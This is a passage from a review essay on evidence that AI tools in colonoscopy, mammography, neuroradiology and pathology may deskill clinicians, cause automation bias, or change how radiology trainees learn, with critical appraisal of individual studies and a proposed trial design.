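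The radiologists' threshold for reporting a nodule might have moved. They had spent two years with software that pointed at small spots, and dismissing harmless marks all day may have made them stricter about what counts as a nodule. After three months without the software, they may have become more cautious and reported anything doubtful. The study did not test this. The change was concentrated in tiny nodules, but that doesn't show whether the threshold moved, because tiny nodules are both the hardest to see and the easiest to leave out of a report on purpose.

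Real skill loss is probably the least likely of the three explanations, because the radiologists recovered in three months with no retraining and then performed better than they had at the start. Still, three months of reading without AI is itself practice, which could have restored a skill that had faded a little.

### A drop in detection at four Polish colonoscopy centres

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have studied the question with more patients and more clinicians. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws the camera while inspecting the lining for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

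An endoscopist searches visually, as a radiologist does when looking for nodules, but she also controls the camera. She can miss an adenoma because it never came into view, and no one can later repeat the search on the same images the way Wu's radiologists did. The results are therefore only suggestive for radiology.

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Its advantage over Wu's measure is that laboratory examination of the tissue decides what counts as an adenoma, so doctors cannot raise their rates by removing harmless bumps. But like any detection rate, it depends partly on how healthy the patients are.

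Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

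Heudel's review probably called this a randomised trial because the centres were taking part in one. Once they had the software, the trial assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date, and the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically. But the 6-point drop comes from comparing patients seen before the software was introduced with patients seen afterwards, and those groups were not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this study with direct evidence on skill retention after AI use. It missed the CT study and two further colonoscopy studies from Japan and Norway.

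### Objections to the Polish study

The patients differed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this a major concern and doubts that statistical adjustment fully corrected for it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. For more than a third of patients in both periods, the records gave no reason for the examination.

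Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see patients with symptoms and other problems from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. That seems doubtful, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones filled slots that screening had left empty. A greater concern is that patients from the back of the waiting lists may differ from those the centres saw before.

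Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients on days with the AI and 22.4% on days without it. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance. If it is real, either the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would lower both later figures even if the doctors had lost no skill.

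Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors got worse, and they argue that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If alternating between AI and no AI weakens doctors on the days without it, the control groups in those trials performed worse than they otherwise would have. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the control group had been using AI. The same question applies to the MASAI breast screening trial, whose radiologists also moved between reading with and without AI.

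Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat a different objection, that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) fell significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to exclude chance. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, and so did cancers (six before, eight after), but a doctor whose attention had slipped would miss small growths first. Large ones are much more obvious, as Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*.

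Siddique also concludes from the study that the best performers lost the most. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points, and the two centres that started at around 22% fell by much less. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Strong performers may have more to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues concede that regression to the mean could explain the pattern at the centres. Anyone picked out for an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three, whatever happens in between, because some of the good result was luck.

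Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years, and Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The study did not record how long they took to withdraw the camera, which Zhou regards as an important omission. A doctor used to AI assistance might withdraw the camera faster, and could slow down again by the next day if someone pointed this out.

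Other experiments make it plausible that AI changes doctors' habits. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite one in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when AI was on. They interpret this as doctors looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. Budzyń and colleagues mention a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected help from AI. A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offers a more generous interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall or working out what a growth is. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if nobody preserves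 the abilities needed when the tool is off or wrong. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the Polish study recorded no improvement in any other skill.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating and say that trials must now determine whether the effect is real. Their assessment is about right. Detection without AI fell at all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved, so something probably changed. The evidence that AI caused the change is much weaker, and the study provides almost no evidence on whether the doctors could still have found the adenomas if they had searched as they used to.

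### Studies in Japan and Norway that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a hospital in Yokohama for three years. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the doctors kept doing colonoscopies both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They split the doctors into two groups, divided at a 25% detection rate before the hospital installed AI, and tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are rising or falling.

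In the rooms without AI, the stronger group improved and the weaker group stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. It suggests that endoscopists who are good at detection learn from the software, and that weaker ones need structured feedback in addition to the software.

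The study is weaker than "robust" suggests, mainly because every group had access to AI. Doctors often get better over three years, and without colleagues who never used AI for comparison, nobody can tell whether the stronger group improved because of the software or would have improved even more without it. The study also took place at one hospital and excluded novices, and its team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly says that the decline in Poland was worst among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

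A Norwegian study is the most informative one on colonoscopy because it measured doctors' performance before, during and after AI use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three clinics. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after the clinic removed it. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study counted patients with at least one polyp that the doctor estimated during the examination to be 5 mm or larger. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022) lists a learning effect after AI use as a primary outcome, so this was a planned part of the study.

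| Share of patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After AI was withdrawn, neither group's performance differed significantly from its level before AI, though some individual doctors improved and others got worse. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither learning nor deskilling.

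For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland, up to a rise to about 31%. The study therefore makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. It was also a weak test of skill loss in this group. AI didn't help them while they had it, and some of the endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

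The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in how the colonoscopies were divided among the doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the rise almost vanished. The analysis did not allow for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should make polyps easier to find, so they could be hiding a small decline. The first and last phases were also an average of 17 months apart. Inexperienced doctors might have improved over that time without any AI, in which case an unchanged rate would be a sign of never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem of time, and they also cite earlier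 research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied never-skilling more directly. Once endoscopists were working independently, those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective, and it included only six people, so a couple of talented trainees in one group could have produced the whole difference.

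Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Budzyń's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI encourages a relaxed way of looking, the habit might last only as long as doctors keep using the software. The CT study also fits this explanation, since performance dropped straight after AI was withdrawn and recovered within three months. The Norwegian study could easily have missed such a brief dip, because the experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those in the AI phase.

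Doctors in the Yokohama study also alternated between AI and no AI but, unlike in the Polish study, their unaided detection held up for three years. Perhaps it dropped at first and recovered, or perhaps the Polish drop was due to the patients. The studies differ too much in software, outcome, patients and length to tell which.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design suits treatments that wear off quickly, but it is risky for a study of skill because whatever a doctor learns or loses in the AI period may carry over into the next. Assigning each radiologist to only one group avoids this problem.

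A hospital network that has not yet bought nodule-detection software could run such a trial by introducing it in stages. It would randomly choose which radiologists get the software now and which get it in a year. All of them would first read a test set without AI. At the end of the year, the AI group would stop using the software, and both groups would read further test sets in the first week and after one and three months. Each test set would contain different scans of matched difficulty, so nobody could benefit from remembering them. Getting used to the test would affect both groups alike, so any gap that opened between them would come from the AI.

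The scans need known answers, from an expert panel and follow-up imaging, and most should be normal, as in ordinary work. The radiologists would mark each suspicious spot and rate how confident they are that it is a nodule, rather than answer yes or no. Researchers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for a range of thresholds, from strict to lenient, and plot the results as a curve. A radiologist whose threshold has shifted moves to another point on the same curve, whereas a loss of skill lowers the whole curve, so that she misses more nodules at the same rate of false alarms.

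Reduced effort is harder to identify because, like lost skill, it lowers the curve. In the earlier illustration, the reader who barely searches 30% of scans has a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 89%. Those two figures give a discriminability of about 1.45 instead of 2, which would suggest that she had lost skill, even though her skill is intact on the scans she searches properly. The trial would therefore have to record reading times and track the radiologists' eyes. A radiologist whose gaze never came near a nodule failed to search that part of the lung, whereas one who looked straight at it and rated it harmless made an error of recognition or judgement.

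The researchers could also try to restore effort by requiring a full search of both lungs and a minimum reading time on a random half of the test scans. If the AI group caught up with the control group on those scans, its members had been searching less carefully, because an instruction would not restore a radiologist's lost ability to tell a nodule from a blood vessel.

People try harder when they know they're being tested, so the AI group might do well on test sets while its ordinary work suffered. To check this, researchers could slip some scans with known answers into the normal worklist, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with mammograms, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on the reports for those scans.

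The trial would also need many more radiologists than Wu and colleagues' CT study. In Norway, the changes in the six experienced doctors' detection rates ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 13, with a standard deviation of about 7. If radiologists varied that much, a trial would need just over 30 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Some of the Norwegian variation came from chance differences in the patients each doctor saw. Long test sets of matched scans would reduce it, perhaps enough to halve the number needed, but that would still be about 30 radiologists in total, ten times as many as in the CT study.

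## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on a wrong output without checking it against the image, and errors of omission, in which she overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert.

An AI error can mislead a radiologist while she searches the image, interprets what she sees, or decides what to do. Suppose software marks a harmless loop in a brain artery as a possible aneurysm (a bulge that can burst). The mark draws her attention away from the rest of the scan. Because she expects an aneurysm, she may mistake the loop for one. Even if she recognises the loop, she may order another scan because she would have to justify ignoring the mark. If the software instead misses a real aneurysm, she may never look at that artery, or may mistake the bulge for a normal branch. She may also suspect an aneurysm but not follow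 it up because the software didn't mark it.

### False marks and wrong suggestions

The 2023 experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which wrong suggestions misled trainees, also included experienced radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

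| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. A department that checked its radiologists only on those cases would not have known which of them could do well without the suggestions.

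The figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated them unaided. The gap between 80% and 20% therefore combines help from the correct suggestions with harm from the wrong ones. Requiring an exact BI-RADS match is also strict, since a radiologist who calls a benign finding "probably benign" counts as wrong.

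In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software's mistakes were real, and on ten of the scans it had marked at least one harmless structure.

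The three residents rated the harmless structures as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the software's false marks. They recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the marks and 9 times without them. Three board-certified radiologists went from 18 "certainly normal" ratings to 14 with the marks, a drop that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 such ratings both with and without the marks.

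The residents also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But the study did not test how readers would cope with an aneurysm that the software missed. Many readers were not worried about misses because they trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, measured a similar problem. When residents had put a case in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in 4.3% of evaluations. An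 experiment that records only whether readers recognised the lesion would therefore miss some of the harm.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error while tracking readers' eyes. The team, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with commercial AI software six weeks later. The researchers chose a set with many real software errors, including 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

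On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers found to five or six. For the 14 women whose mammograms the software wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women cleared to five or six.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an editorial on the study, written by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna. Clauser writes that the readers judged false alarms well but failed to resist false reassurance. This difference makes sense, because a reader can dismiss a false mark by recognising it as false, but has to search the whole image to find a missed cancer. Clauser also argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

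However, the readers' decision threshold may simply have risen in the second round, which would explain both changes without any resistance to the false alarms. The software's scores could have caused that shift, because it marked every spot that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it unaided, but only two did so with the software. If the low scores explain the drop, readers were following the software on false alarms as well as on missed cancers. Practice or memory could also have contributed, since everyone did the unaided round first.

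The eye-tracking results suggest that the readers searched slightly less. On cancers the software missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract and Taib's comments to the press link them to false marks. Fixations did not change on cases the software got right.

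The lower rate means about one fewer fixation over a 25-second reading. That seems too little to explain four or five more missed cancers out of 14, although one fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer. Some readers probably saw something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

An earlier experiment found a clearer change in how radiologists search images. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms had cancer. With AI, reading time hardly changed, but the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4.

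The radiologists also became more accurate. Their area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without.

Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient, which is fair when the software marks the right place. If the cancer is somewhere else in the breast, the same narrower search could lead the radiologist to miss it. Gommers told RSNA that the risk from erroneous AI information seems relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. This may be true of how often the software errs, but we can't infer from it how often a radiologist would catch the error.

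Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since human readers may dismiss the extra false marks. This would reduce missed cancers, the more dangerous error, but the extra marks could slow reading. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The residents in Kim's study were poor at dismissing false marks, so a setting that suits experienced readers might be wrong for trainees.

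### Tumour cell estimates in pathology

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because many genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. Pathologists usually make the estimate quickly by eye, and they often disagree.

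In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

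The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted overturned judgements using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Suppose the true figure and the pathologist's first estimate are both 20%, but the AI gives 40%. If the pathologist then settles on 30%, she has changed a correct answer (too little tumour for the test) to a wrong one. Pathologists made this kind of change in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, they corrected a wrong first estimate after receiving correct advice. The advice therefore overturned more correct answers than wrong ones at this cut-off, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

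The 7% figure is 38 reversals out of all 560 estimates, including those where the pathologist was wrong at first or the AI was right. The rate at which participants abandoned a correct answer when they met wrong advice must therefore have been higher than 7%. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) mistakenly describes the figure as seven in every 100 cases in which the pathologist was right at first. But the AI probably did not cause all 38 reversals. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and people whose estimates are typically off by 13 points or more will sometimes land on the other side of 25% when they judge the same image again.

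Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the participants moved towards the AI's figure:

weight given to the AI = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

In the example, this is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate 0.55. Averaging two independent opinions is sensible if they are equally good. But the participants also moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though not as far.

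With the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 overturned judgements with the countdown and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, therefore concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

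This is plausible but weakly supported. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied so much, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a real difference in frequency. A ten-second countdown is also unlike the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

### How far expertise protects

In most experiments, experienced clinicians follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but still sometimes follow it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In Rosbach's experiment, the statistical model predicts that people with over 15 years' experience rely on the AI about 0.18 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five. Average reliance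 was about 0.5, so the most experienced people still gave the AI considerable weight. A small mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors by experience.

Years of experience are a rough measure of skill. Taib's study is more direct because the same people read the same images with and without AI. They found about 71% of the cancers that the software missed when they read without it, but 39% when they used it. So a reader's unaided skill seems to limit how many AI errors she can catch, and her trust in the software, the display and the workload affect how much of that skill she uses.

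Warning clinicians about AI errors may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In the mammography pilot, trying to shape radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand also made no significant difference.

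Clinicians' confidence is a poor warning sign of AI errors. Participants in Rosbach's experiment felt more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely on it slightly less. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed their confidence but not their diagnosis, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement.

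*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that people can also err by rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Rosbach and colleagues observed some of this when the AI disagreed with participants about which side of the 25% cut-off a sample fell on. Participants usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right.

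The evidence is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with the same advice plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice about a third of the time without the heatmap, whether they saw it before or after forming an opinion, and about 18% of the time with the heatmap.

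The heatmaps may not explain all of that apparently large benefit, because they always came in the last session, when the radiologists had already read the mammograms twice. The researchers had also changed the software's recommendation, while the heatmap probably still reflected its original reading. If so, a mismatch between the two could have alerted the radiologists, which wouldn't happen with a genuine software error. When they saw the advice first, the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but this difference is also uncertain because there were only two radiologists at each level of experience.

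In another experiment, however, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that heatmaps can make a wrong assessment more convincing and says they should prompt readers to look again.

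### When clinicians and software do better together

Experiments on automation bias include far more AI errors than clinicians normally see. In the MASAI breast screening trial, errors occurred at their natural rate, and reading with AI did better than standard double reading. Radiologists told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the benefit held in both dense and non-dense breasts. Pesapane also describes a study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

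These results are compatible with Taib's. If m is the share of cancers that the software misses, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, then their sensitivity on the other cancers has to rise by at least this much for the software to do no overall harm:

required gain = 32 × m ÷ (1 − m)

The required gain is 3.6 points if the software misses 10% of cancers and 17 points if it misses 35%, as in Taib's test set. In Gommers's study, sensitivity across all the cancers rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. Software that rarely misses a cancer can therefore help patients overall even if readers are bad at catching its misses.

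But the 32-point loss may change as software improves. Taib's readers had little experience using AI. After a year with software that misses one cancer in 20, they would have more reason to trust an unmarked mammogram, so they might search it less carefully and be less likely to catch the remaining misses. In a second editorial on the study, which AuntMinnie also describes, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for research on how radiologists' interactions with AI change as they gain experience with it.

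A clinician and software that make different mistakes can outperform either one alone, but only if the clinician recognises which of them is wrong. In their joint statement, the radiology societies question whether clinicians do this reliably. The neuroradiologists in Kim's study came close to doing so. The software marked the aneurysms but also raised false alarms on half of the scans, although this record partly reflects how the researchers chose the scans. The neuroradiologists accepted nearly all of the correct marks and rejected most of the false ones. With the software's help, they found 97% of the aneurysms and had a specificity of 94%, compared with 94% and 88% unaided, though this improvement could be chance. The residents accepted all of the correct marks but also more of the false ones, and their specificity was 66%.

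## How radiology trainees learn when AI is present

In Kim's aneurysm experiment, the residents gained more from the software than anyone else, but they also followed more of its false marks. Both results describe their performance with the software on. A resident has years of training ahead, so what she retains from each case matters more, and that depends on which parts of the work she still does herself.

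### What a resident learns from a corrected report

A radiology resident normally reads a scan alone first. She searches it, decides which findings matter and drafts a report. A senior radiologist then looks at the same scan, corrects the draft and, if there is time, explains the corrections. Suppose the resident made a mistake about a nodule behind the heart. If she didn't see it, she learns from the correction that she doesn't search that area properly. If she saw it but called it a blood vessel, she needs practice at recognising nodules. If she recognised it but advised no follow-up, her judgement was at fault. Because the draft records what she could do without help, she can compare her thinking with an expert's.

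When software marks nodules before a resident reads the scan, she doesn't find out which ones she would have missed. Her report includes them, so the senior radiologist has nothing to correct and doesn't notice the gap in her skill either. Software that drafts the report also decides which findings to mention, how to express doubt and what to recommend. The resident edits the software's draft, and her supervisor can't easily tell whether a mistake came from her or the software. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, describes a similar problem, citing a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

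Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a trainee has no earlier, higher level of skill for comparison. The Dutch residents described earlier gained about 17 percentage points on image questions in their first year. If AI had cut that gain to 10 points, the residents would still have improved, and their teachers would probably have been satisfied. Only a comparison with similar residents who trained without AI would have revealed the loss.

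### Better readings while the AI is on

Most studies of residents and AI measure how well residents read images while using AI. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), AI raised senior residents' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1% and junior residents' from 56.9% to 61.6%. These gains help patients, but they do not show that the residents learned anything.

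Reviewers sometimes treat trainees' better results with AI as evidence about education. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) cites an experiment in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis on 55% of brain MRI scans with AI and 30% without it, and takes this as a sign of AI's educational potential. The gap shows how much the trainees depended on the software for those scans, but it doesn't show whether they could diagnose more scans alone afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* is more careful about RADHawk, a tool that recommends relevant reference material while a resident writes a report. Residents who used it finished each case 162 seconds sooner and scored 14% higher for accuracy, but they still had the tool during the test.

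In a thyroid ultrasound study, *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* (2024), 26 novices took a test of 120 images, studied 3,000 more images with the answers attached, and then repeated the test, first without AI and then with it. Any improvement between the first two tests comes from learning (or from having seen the test before), and most of any further improvement comes from the AI.

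### Eight residents and 150 chest X-rays

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents used chest X-rays to score how severely COVID-19 had affected patients' lungs, giving each of six lung regions 0 to 3 points, for a total of 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI scores available at the click of a button, and 50 with AI scores on screen from the start. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores 70% of the time.

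Agreement among the residents, measured by intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.665 without AI, 0.788 with AI on demand and 0.813 with AI always on. The paper's abstract reports the relative rise from 0.665 to 0.813 as a 22% improvement.

Eight people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more, even if the suggestion is wrong. But the residents also came closer to a consensus score from five experienced radiologists, so the suggestions were mostly good. The three conditions used different X-rays, which is a weakness, although the sets with AI were if anything slightly harder for the experienced radiologists.

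Savardi and colleagues also looked at X-rays on which the AI was off by more than the 2 points their experts considered acceptable. Between 2 and 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Beyond 3 points, the residents' errors levelled off at an average of just under 3. It seems generous to call the residents resilient to AI errors, as Savardi and colleagues do. The residents apparently resisted glaring errors but went along with moderate ones, and nobody knows how they would have scored those X-rays alone.

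The study did not test the residents without AI afterwards. The "upskilling" it reports is better performance while using AI, so the study cannot show whether the residents learned more or less than they would have without AI.

The residents' questionnaire answers are more useful for planning their training. They consulted the AI mainly for feedback, such as a second opinion on their own score, and preferred to see its answer after forming their own. None of them wanted to work without it. Savardi and colleagues point out that discussing cases with senior colleagues is crucial for learning, but understaffed departments often lack the time. They propose AI as an additional tutor available around the clock.

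### Trials of AI as a teacher

Several randomised trials have tested trainees after they learned with AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images in one of three ways. Those who studied alone later scored 38 out of 100, those who studied with diagnostic software scored 52, and those with an expert teacher scored 54. With so few residents, these scores are very uncertain. In an 18-month multicentre trial on thyroid nodules, residents who trained with AI and residents who received specialty training both became more accurate than those with conventional training.

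The thyroid trial would be strong evidence against never-skilling if the residents took their tests without AI, but the review does not make clear whether they did. The review recommends that future trials compare AI-trained and conventionally trained residents on cases without AI, and calls this the top research priority.

AI's mistakes can also be teaching material. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* (2026), ultrasound residents attended a 90-minute class on thyroid nodules. The teacher led one group through cases in which the AI assessed the same nodule differently depending on the angle of the image. The other group had the same teacher and class length but did not see the AI outputs. Comparing the groups can therefore show what working through the AI's inconsistencies adds to ordinary teaching.

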